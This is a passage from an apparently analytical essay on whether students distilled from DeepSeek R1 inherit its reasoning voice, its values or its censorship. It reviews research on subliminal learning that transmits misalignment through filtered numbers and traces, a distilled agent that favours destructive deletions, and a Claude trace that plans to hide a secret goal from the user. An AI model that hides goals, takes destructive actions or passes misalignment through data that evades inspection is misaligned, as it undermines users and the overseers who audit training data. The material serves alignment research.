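Even the highest rate among the students amounts to only about 30 prompts. Most were about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the student usually wrote some kind of trace before refusing. The starting model made little difference. Naseh and colleagues suspect that the students' training data accidentally included a few censored responses.

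The students therefore write like R1 without sharing its politics, as the register reading predicts. But R1 may have acquired many of its refusals in its final stage of training, after the students' data was generated, in which case the students had little to inherit. R1 also leaves its trace empty when it censors, so the responses that show its politics are not the ones that best show its voice. The result shows that a student can take on a teacher's voice without its politics, but not that distillation on traces would filter out political values the teacher already had.

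A second experiment tested how easily a student picks up refusals from its training data. Naseh and colleagues added censored responses about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With only 30 added, the student gave censored responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its reasoning scores were close to those of a student trained without the censored responses on both MATH-500 (81.2% versus 84.6%) and GPQA Diamond (43.4% versus 41.9%).

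The wording of the added responses mattered too. Adding ten of R1's stock statements produced a censorship rate of 82.0%, while adding ten copies of a single refusal produced 98.5%. The additions also made the student censor other Chinese topics and answer more science questions without a reasoning trace. It had apparently learned to skip the trace as well as to avoid the subject. A student can pick up a refusal from a handful of examples by ordinary imitation, without taking on whatever else accompanies that refusal in the teacher.

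### Safety after training on mathematics

R1's students may also respond differently from R1 to dangerous requests, but there is little evidence on what they inherit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, used a prompt to give personalities to R1's 32B student and to QwQ-32B, then sent them harmful requests. The two models gave unsafe responses 15% to 18% of the time. Determining what the student inherited would also require matching figures for R1 and for the student's original Qwen model.

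If a distilled model becomes less safe, the cause might be the mathematics it was trained on instead of the teacher. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning made models more willing to comply with harmful requests in most cases, and that harder problems had a larger effect. Researchers could separate the two causes by training copies of one model on equally difficult problems, using a different teacher's reasoning traces for each copy. If all the copies became less safe to the same degree, the teacher's values would not be the explanation.

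Reasoning traces can also reduce the spread of bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen3-32B's responses to prompts that openly asked for bad behaviour, then tested it for broader misalignment, meaning harmful or malicious behaviour. When a later prompt repeated the request, the model was misaligned in 18.4% of cases if the training responses came from a model that wasn't reasoning, 6.3% if they came from a reasoning model with its traces removed, and 3.1% if the traces were included. The proposed explanation is that a trace gives an innocent reason for the behaviour, such as "the user wants an incorrect answer". On this account, the student learns from the motive stated in the trace, regardless of its tone.

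### Values in harmless-looking text

The strongest evidence that traces can carry more than style comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a teacher passes on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it. Going by the account of Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the experiments had this design:

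1. The researchers gave a teacher a trait, either through a prompt such as "You love owls" or by fine-tuning it to behave harmfully.
2. The teacher wrote number sequences, computer code or reasoning traces for mathematics problems.
3. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. For number sequences from a harmful teacher, they also removed numbers with bad associations.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on what remained and tested it for the trait.

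After training only on numbers, students of a teacher that preferred owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Students of a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happened with traces as well as with numbers and code. A person could therefore read every trace in a training set, find only ordinary mathematics, and still produce a harmful student by training on it.

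Askin and colleagues ran a related experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. Students then learned from these teachers on either harmless general prompts or MATH, a set of competition-style problems. A language model judged how often each student's responses to other prompts were coherent but harmful. The rate was 6.7% for the students before training and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

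| How the student learned | General prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| It imitated the teacher's responses | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| It wrote its own responses and the teacher scored each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| It matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On mathematics, imitation alone nearly quadrupled the rate of harmful responses. The middle row is even more relevant to voice, because those students took on their teacher's values without seeing any text it had written. They kept writing in their own manner, and the teacher only made some tokens more or less likely.

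Another comparison supports the same conclusion. When students matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on MATH's human-written reference solutions, their rate reached 21.8%, compared with 28.0% on solutions the teacher had written. The human-written solutions thus produced about 70% of the rise that the teacher's solutions did.

Training on mathematics may account for part of these increases, given the findings of *When Thinking Backfires*. But Askin and colleagues also started with misaligned students, and an aligned teacher made them safer whichever text they used. In another test, they changed the teacher and the source of the text separately. Students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave harmful responses to 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts, and to 61.5% when a different misaligned model had written the text. When that other model was the teacher and the model misaligned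 on medical tutoring had written the text, the rate was 5.0%. The teacher largely determined which harmful tendencies the student acquired, and the text affected how strong they were.

Subliminal learning also works for more complicated behaviour than a preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files, then had it write number sequences. Students trained to match its probabilities on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait.

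In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. They trained a teacher to delete things, had it perform tasks that needed no deletion, and discarded every record containing a word such as "remove" or "wipe". A student trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for an untrained model. In two of the three runs, the filter had removed most of the teacher's records, but it removed almost none of the control teachers' records. Each surviving record was harmless, but the collection was skewed, which inspecting records one at a time would miss.

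### Wording without meaning

In subliminal learning, a student acquires values that its training text never mentions. This would support the persona reading if the teacher's voice carried those values, but it's unclear that it does. Gisler and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of wording. They had two versions of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. One version was prompted to love a particular animal, and the other had no such prompt. Another language model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from each version.

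| Animal | Extra preference after training on the animal lover's paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | +2.6 points |
| Wolf | +2.1 points |

The preference passed to the student even when the original sentences insulted the animal. Students trained on paraphrases of sentences like "Dolphins are vicious bullies" showed a preference for dolphins that was 18.1 points higher if the paraphrasing model had that preference. So word choice can pass on a value even when the meaning of the text stays the same or contradicts that value.

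But both sets of paraphrases came from one model following the same instructions, and the researchers found no suspicious vocabulary in the dolphin lover's set. A reader would hardly call the difference between the sets a voice. It seems to lie in many small preferences for one acceptable word over another, which are subtler than verbal habits like "Hmm" and "Wait".

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question how robust the effect is. With LoRA, it was strongest when the extra matrices were medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained with the standard prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", mentioned wolves as its favourite in 50.4% of responses under that prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, close to the original 8.9%.

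That dependence is some evidence against the persona reading. A value should hold across situations, but this preference depended on a phrase the student had seen in training, much as a register depends on its setting. Askin and colleagues' student models, however, gave harmful responses across several subjects and kinds of task, so misalignment may spread more widely than a preference for an animal.

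The claim about full training is also in dispute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning after training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 and 7 billion. Until someone repeats the test on larger models, it remains uncertain how much the effect matters for developers who train every weight.

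### When teacher and student have different base models

In the original experiments, the preference for owls passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński and colleagues point out. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. A simplified version starts with a teacher whose weights have moved a small distance $\Delta_T$ from a starting point it shares with the student. If the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

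$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. In an invented example, a model has two weights and one output, with $J = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta_T = (0.3, 0.1)$. The teacher's and student's outputs differ by 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 changes the student's weights by $(0.05, 0.10)$. If a fondness for owls depended only on the first weight, the student would acquire a sixth of it in one step, even if the output were a number. A student with a different base model has a different $J$, and its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, so the guarantee no longer applies.

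Transfer is still possible without the guarantee. Tang and colleagues trained many small students on number sequences from teachers that favored a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
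|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect was usually rare and small. The medians exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, so the average effect across all students was even smaller.

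Ordinary language may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered prose, and reasoning traces are mostly prose. However, Gisler and colleagues note that the text in one of those studies still contained associations with the trait. In the deletion experiment, a Qwen student with a Llama teacher also deleted more than an untrained Qwen model. Distillation in general may explain part of that increase, since Dang and colleagues also saw an increase in a control student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions.

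R1's official students don't share its base model, so on this evidence they are unlikely to have absorbed much of R1's character from its math solutions. The risk is greater in self-distillation, where teacher and student share a base model. R1 itself was trained this way, on traces from Dev2. If Dev2 had picked up an unwanted value, R1 could have inherited it even from correct solutions. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through repeated rounds of distillation and found that they generally faded or held steady rather than growing stronger.

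### Rewriting one teacher's traces in several voices

None of these experiments changes the voice of a reasoning trace and then measures the student's values. To test this, researchers could take one set of mathematical traces in which every step is correct and rewrite them in R1's hesitant voice, in plain prose, and in a brash voice that expresses no doubt, keeping the steps and checks the same. They would then train copies of one model on each version and ask the copies about subjects far from mathematics, such as whether to take a risky investment or when to admit ignorance.

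If the persona reading is right, the students trained on hesitant traces should give more cautious and modest answers, but if the register reading is right, the three groups should differ only in how they write.

In this design, the model that rewrites the traces may pass on its own values, as the dolphin-loving model did in the paraphrase experiment. One neutral model would therefore have to produce all three versions, including the one that already sounds like R1. Repeating this test with a misaligned original teacher would show whether rewriting removes the harmful influence. It might remove some of it, because word frequencies alone can carry a preference, and a change of voice alters them throughout a trace. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only their frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference, though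 OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

A final round with a student from a different model family than the teacher would show whether any influence the voice has can extend to models like R1's official students, which also come from a different family than their teacher.

### Playing a character while thinking in R1's voice

If the trace voice is a register tied to a situation, a model should be able to think like R1 and then answer as someone else. Researchers could test this by asking a student of R1 to play a haughty duke, counting "Hmm" and "Wait" in the trace, and having judges rate how much the trace and the answer each sound like a duke. If lines like "Okay, the user wants me to be a duke" kept appearing in the trace before a haughty answer, that would support the register reading. If the trace also turned haughty, its voice would look more like part of whichever character the model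 is playing.

Li and colleagues' personality experiments include 6,400 traces from R1's 32B student and QwQ under ten assigned personalities. These traces could help test whether values come with voice, but the study analyzed them for safety. A rough classification of their sentences found that the safer of the two models more often recalled its rules and corrected itself. The results are also a reason not to infer a model's values from the personality it is assigned. On Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable personality was among the safest when the researchers assigned it by prompt. When they produced the same traits by steering the model's activations, the model gave unsafe responses 81.8% of the time, more than with any other personality. The same reversal appeared in R1's 32B student.

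Asking a model directly to change how it thinks mostly fails. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the model's reasoning trace, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

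Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both made control worse. One OLMo model's score fell more than tenfold during its training. OpenAI tested formatting and vocabulary, not self-talk, so the results are only indirect evidence about R1's voice. They suggest that a model has difficulty dropping the trace register on request, whereas people can usually switch registers when asked.

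This rigidity is probably a habit from training, though a defender of the persona reading could take it as a sign of character. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers but seldom rewards following instructions about the trace, such as keeping to lowercase letters. Further training can change the habit quickly, as it did when the chemistry student stopped writing "wait".

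## Competing accounts of who speaks in a copied trace

When a student of R1 writes "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", it is unclear who "I" is. It could be the assistant, thinking before it answers, or a separate author who plans what the assistant will say. Some researchers find several voices in a trace, and others say nobody is speaking. Most of these accounts concern reasoning models in general, but each has implications for a student trained on another model's traces.

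### The assistant, thinking

The theory closest to the persona reading comes from Anthropic. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who has learned to write many characters by predicting human text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with this character. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

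On one account, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that input, because training should make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain why models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, since someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is more likely to be malicious. It would also explain why the effect disappears when the training prompts request insecure code, since complying with a request is not a sign of malice.

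Marks and colleagues discuss traces only briefly. They expect a trace to stay readable if the model treats it as part of the Assistant's behaviour. But they say it is unclear whether models do this, or whether the trace is a computation that helps produce that behaviour. The model must therefore represent the trace as part of the Assistant's behaviour for the theory to support the view that the Assistant is thinking in it.

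Suppose it does. A student that learns to write "I'm not super confident" should then become more diffident in its answers too, but how much more depends on the situation. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of their theory in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. Each hedge would then multiply the odds that the writer is diffident by

$$\frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{diffident writer})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{confident writer})}$$

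As an invented example, if diffident people hedge in 30% of finished answers and confident people in 2%, one hedge multiplies the odds that the writer is diffident by 15. If confident people hedge 25% of the time when thinking aloud, and diffident people still hedge 30% of the time, the factor is only 1.2. A marker that opens a trace could therefore make hedging weaker evidence of the writer's character, as an explicit request does for insecure code. Even weak evidence would build up over hundreds of thousands of traces, unless confident and diffident people hedge equally often when thinking aloud. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the theory is somewhat too strong, and nobody has measured these probabilities in a model, so the theory is compatible with either outcome for R1's students.

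Two examples from Marks and colleagues also point to different accounts of who speaks in the trace. When they started Claude Opus 4's trace with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips" and planned, in the first person, how to hide it from the user. That trace is written as the assistant's private thoughts. But when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its trace and then began its answer with "No". Marks and colleagues suggest that the model had conflicting expectations, that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it says no to simple arithmetic questions. Alternatively, the trace and the answer may have different authors.

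### A separate author

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the usual example of a model whose reasoning seems to have an author separate from the assistant. OpenAI's documentation for the model's format includes a sample trace for a question about the weather in Tokyo. The trace starts with "User asks", quotes the question, and continues "We need to use", followed by the name of a weather tool. This sounds like someone handling a request on the assistant's behalf, although the format labels the message as the assistant's. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show such text to end users.

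In online forums, some researchers and users argue that the traces of OpenAI's models have a different persona from the answers. They say the traces sound like a detached planner working out what the assistant should say, while Claude's traces sound like Claude. Some published excerpts from o3 give this view some support, since they describe how ChatGPT typically responds as though ChatGPT were someone else. However, other excerpts seem to use "I", "we" and "Myself" interchangeably. OpenAI's prompts also identify the model as ChatGPT, so the name would probably appear in its traces anyway.

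A related argument from these discussions is that a developer who wants the same character in traces and answers would have to train it into the traces, either by rewarding the character's manner there or by fine-tuning on examples of it. Training on answers alone does not seem to be enough, since OpenAI's models have a fairly consistent character in their answers but show little of it in their traces. The reason to train the traces would be that training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a good action. This might strengthen the assistant's own motives if they led to the action, but might improve only the guessing if a planner guessed what the assistant should do. The argument is speculative, and people at OpenAI have reportedly replied that their models' character is fairly robust despite the planner.

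DeepSeek trained R1 to write conversational traces and formal answers, but this doesn't establish whether R1 has one character or two. The chemistry student learned to write its teacher's replies as traces, which suggests that training can produce the separation.

On this account, a student trained only on traces should take on the trace author's manner but keep its own assistant persona. The author could still influence the answers, because the model reads the trace before writing them. Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility, an "actor", which is a further persona that plays the Assistant and may distort the part. Researchers could look for such a persona by asking a student the same questions with its trace switched on and off. If the teacher's tendencies appeared in the answers only when the trace was on, they would probably belong to the trace's author.

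### Several voices

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that models such as R1 reason well because their traces simulate a discussion among people with different personalities and expertise. They gave 8,262 problems to R1-0528, QwQ-32B and four ordinary chat models. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count how often each trace contained a question followed by an answer, a shift in perspective, a conflict between perspectives, or a reconciliation of them.

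R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective, after adjusting for the problem and trace length. The differences between QwQ and the matching Qwen chat model were larger. Gemini also divided each trace among speakers and completed a short personality questionnaire for each one. Gemini found seven perspectives in R1's attempt to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, including an inventive one and one that objected to added meanings. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's attempt.

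To validate this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speaker labels from transcripts of public debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and when there were two speakers, it attributed 82% of the tokens correctly. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show whether Gemini would find several people in a transcript of one person thinking aloud. It seems likely that it would, because "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives even if one person is correcting a mistake. Transcripts of individuals solving problems aloud would be a good control.

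Kim and colleagues conclude that this social reasoning emerges through reinforcement learning rather than human supervision or fine-tuning. But according to DeepSeek's own records, people rewrote the example traces for R1 in a conversational style before reinforcement learning began. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of those rewritten traces.

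A second experiment avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct results and the right format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model increasingly asked itself questions and contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues report that by step 120 two personas had appeared and recognised themselves as a group by writing "we". However, mathematicians working alone also write "we", so the word by itself doesn't show that there is more than one speaker.

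Kim and colleagues also steered R1's 8B Llama student with a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening the feature raised the student's accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The result of weakening it is better evidence of what the student normally does. All four conversational behaviours became rarer, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, so the student seems to have depended little on them for the puzzles it could already solve. Their statistical model attributes only about a fifth of the large gain to increases in checking, planning and similar strategies, so the rest still needs explaining.

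Kim and colleagues' final experiment is the closest to distillation. They had Qwen2.5-32B write dialogues in which defined personas took turns solving problems, as well as monologues that solved the same problems correctly in one voice. They fine-tuned small models on either the dialogues or the monologues, then trained them all on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

| Student | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
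|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The dialogues gave students a better start, including students from another model family. But the sample monologue that Kim and colleagues print goes straight to its solution. The dialogues probably contained more alternatives and checks, which could explain the advantage even if having several speakers made no difference. A fairer comparison would put the same alternatives and checks into a monologue.

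Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion. In either case, R1's students should learn a set of roles. They would have no reason to become diffident overall, because only one of the voices would be diffident. Deleting the sceptical voice should also remove most of the checks. However, two OLMo students kept much of their extra verification after researchers deleted nearly all their hesitation from the weights, which is some evidence against this prediction.

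### No speaker

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to all such readings. They name the study of societies of thought, among others, and argue that such analyses are often qualitative and don't establish a direct connection between the story in a trace and the result. This criticism is only partly fair to Kim and colleagues. Their steering and training experiments do connect conversational text with accuracy, but don't show that the text has several speakers.

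Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve results. They deny that users can rely on the words to learn what the model is doing. In their view, a trace may sound human because the model imitates "cultural routines" in its training data, which is close to the register reading. They suggest treating the trace as an addition the model makes to its own prompt. If *T* is the task and *A* the added text, training favours additions for which

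$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

Nothing in this condition requires *A* to be readable or to have a speaker.

The best evidence for their position comes from comparing how traces affect student models with how they affect people. In one of the group's studies, R1's long traces produced more accurate students than the alternatives did, but people rated them the least interpretable. In another, showing people a trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. DeepSeek had warned of this risk when it explained R1's conversational style.

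Some of Kambhampati and colleagues' other claims go too far. They argue that "aha" can't signal a sudden change of state, because the model has no such internal state and differs afterwards only in having one more token in its context. But Ward and colleagues measured a backtracking direction in R1's student before it changed course, and that direction is an internal state, whether or not it represents a realisation. Kambhampati and colleagues also say that R1's performance worsened when DeepSeek trained it on curated English traces. In DeepSeek's figures, the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad but slightly higher on AIME.

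If a trace has no speaker, a student should learn equally well from any consistent text that makes correct answers more likely, and the student's first-person remarks should be unreliable as reports about itself. The rare-disease student that kept referring to a "ground truth" it had never seen fits the second prediction. An extreme version of this account is harder to reconcile with the finding that students learn less when a trace's steps are shuffled, even though the words stay the same.

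| Who speaks | What a student should learn from traces alone | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The character that the traces suggest, in answers as well as traces | A new voice in traces with no change in answers or decisions |
| A separate author | A new manner in traces, which affects answers only through the trace | The same changes in answers when the trace is off |
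| Several voices | A set of contrasting roles | Checks that survive the loss of the sceptical voice |
| Nobody | Whatever text makes correct answers more likely | First-person remarks that reliably match the student's own state |

### The argument from transfer

The argument for the register reading draws on how easily the voice spreads:

1. The trace voice passes between unrelated models with little training.
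2. It passes without the teacher's character.
3. A manner of writing that passes in this way is a register.

It would follow that the trace voice is a register.

The claim about easy transfer is well supported. Training on R1's responses to fewer than a thousand problems gave a Qwen base model R1's self-talk, and a few hundred responses from a new teacher were enough to change which teacher a student resembled. The word "unrelated" needs some qualification, because base models from different companies are trained on much the same web pages, which for recent models may have included R1's traces. It is also unclear how much training a student needs to acquire the whole voice rather than a recognisable part of it.

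There is less evidence that the voice passes without the teacher's character. R1's official students acquired almost none of its political refusals, but R1 may have learned many of those too late to pass them on, and political refusals are only one part of a character. The persona reading most directly predicts that students acquire the temperament R1's voice suggests, such as diffidence or caution, but nobody has tested this.

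Easy transfer does not by itself show that the copied voice is a register. A pupil can learn long division from a teacher without becoming like the teacher, but long division is a procedure. The argument could therefore rule out the teacher's persona and still leave open whether "Wait" is a way of writing or a working part of a method. Even a way of writing could spread without being tied to any situation, as an accent does. Showing that the voice is a register also requires evidence that it varies with the situation.

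R1's students hedge more in their traces than in their answers, but DeepSeek trained them on examples of both, so they may have copied the difference. The chemistry student began to write phrases of reconsideration again when told that its answer was wrong, which is more useful evidence but still only suggestive. Reasoning models have difficulty changing their traces on request, which points the other way unless the difficulty is only a habit from training.

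### Three objections

The main objection is that a persona can also transfer with little training. A base model has read about many characters and seen many kinds of writing, so a few examples might be enough to select either. Marks and colleagues describe a case that is especially hard to explain on the register reading, because training on vocabulary led a model to behave like someone from another time. Researchers trained the model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

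The best reply is to concede that ease of transfer can't decide between the two readings, and to rest the argument on what fails to transfer. The easier it is to install a persona, the more surprising it would be if a student learned a teacher's voice from hundreds of thousands of examples without also acquiring its character. A clear negative result on a test of temperament would therefore be strong evidence, which makes the lack of good tests more serious. The bird names are also stronger evidence about a writer than "Hmm" is, because few people outside a particular period used those names, whereas all sorts of people say "hmm" when working something out. In terms of the earlier ratio, an archaic bird name multiplies the odds of one kind of writer by a large factor and "Hmm" by a factor near 1.

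A defender of the persona reading could also say that the student plays its teacher's character, but only inside the trace. If this character affected only the wording of traces, calling it a persona would add nothing to calling it a register. The objection has more substance if the character has preferences that affect the conclusions reached in the trace, such as how to settle a moral dilemma or which of two jobs to choose.

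A character meant for one part of a text may also affect other parts. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for help with a dice problem or with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. If R1's students have a character in their traces, some of it should also appear in their answers. DeepSeek's formal example answers might suppress it, so a fair test would need students trained on traces alone.

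The remaining objection is that register and character are hard to separate. Someone who constantly hedges is a hesitant person, wherever the habit came from. Kim and colleagues, for example, found much more variation in neuroticism among the voices in R1's traces than among those in DeepSeek-V3's, but they used Gemini to infer personality from the traces themselves. A phrase like "I'm not sure" could count as evidence of anxiety even if it was only the usual way to begin a check.

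The reply is that the difference is one of degree, but researchers can still measure it by testing whether hesitant writing goes with hesitant decisions. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer, takes away $k$ points for a wrong one, and gives nothing for passing. A student whose chance of being right is $p$ gains on average by answering whenever

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. The two groups of students proposed earlier, one trained on hesitant traces and the other on plain versions of the same traces, could take this test on questions that both groups get right about 85% of the time. If the students trained on hesitant traces answered as readily as the others, their hedging would be a habit of style, but if they declined to answer much more often, it would have become a trait.
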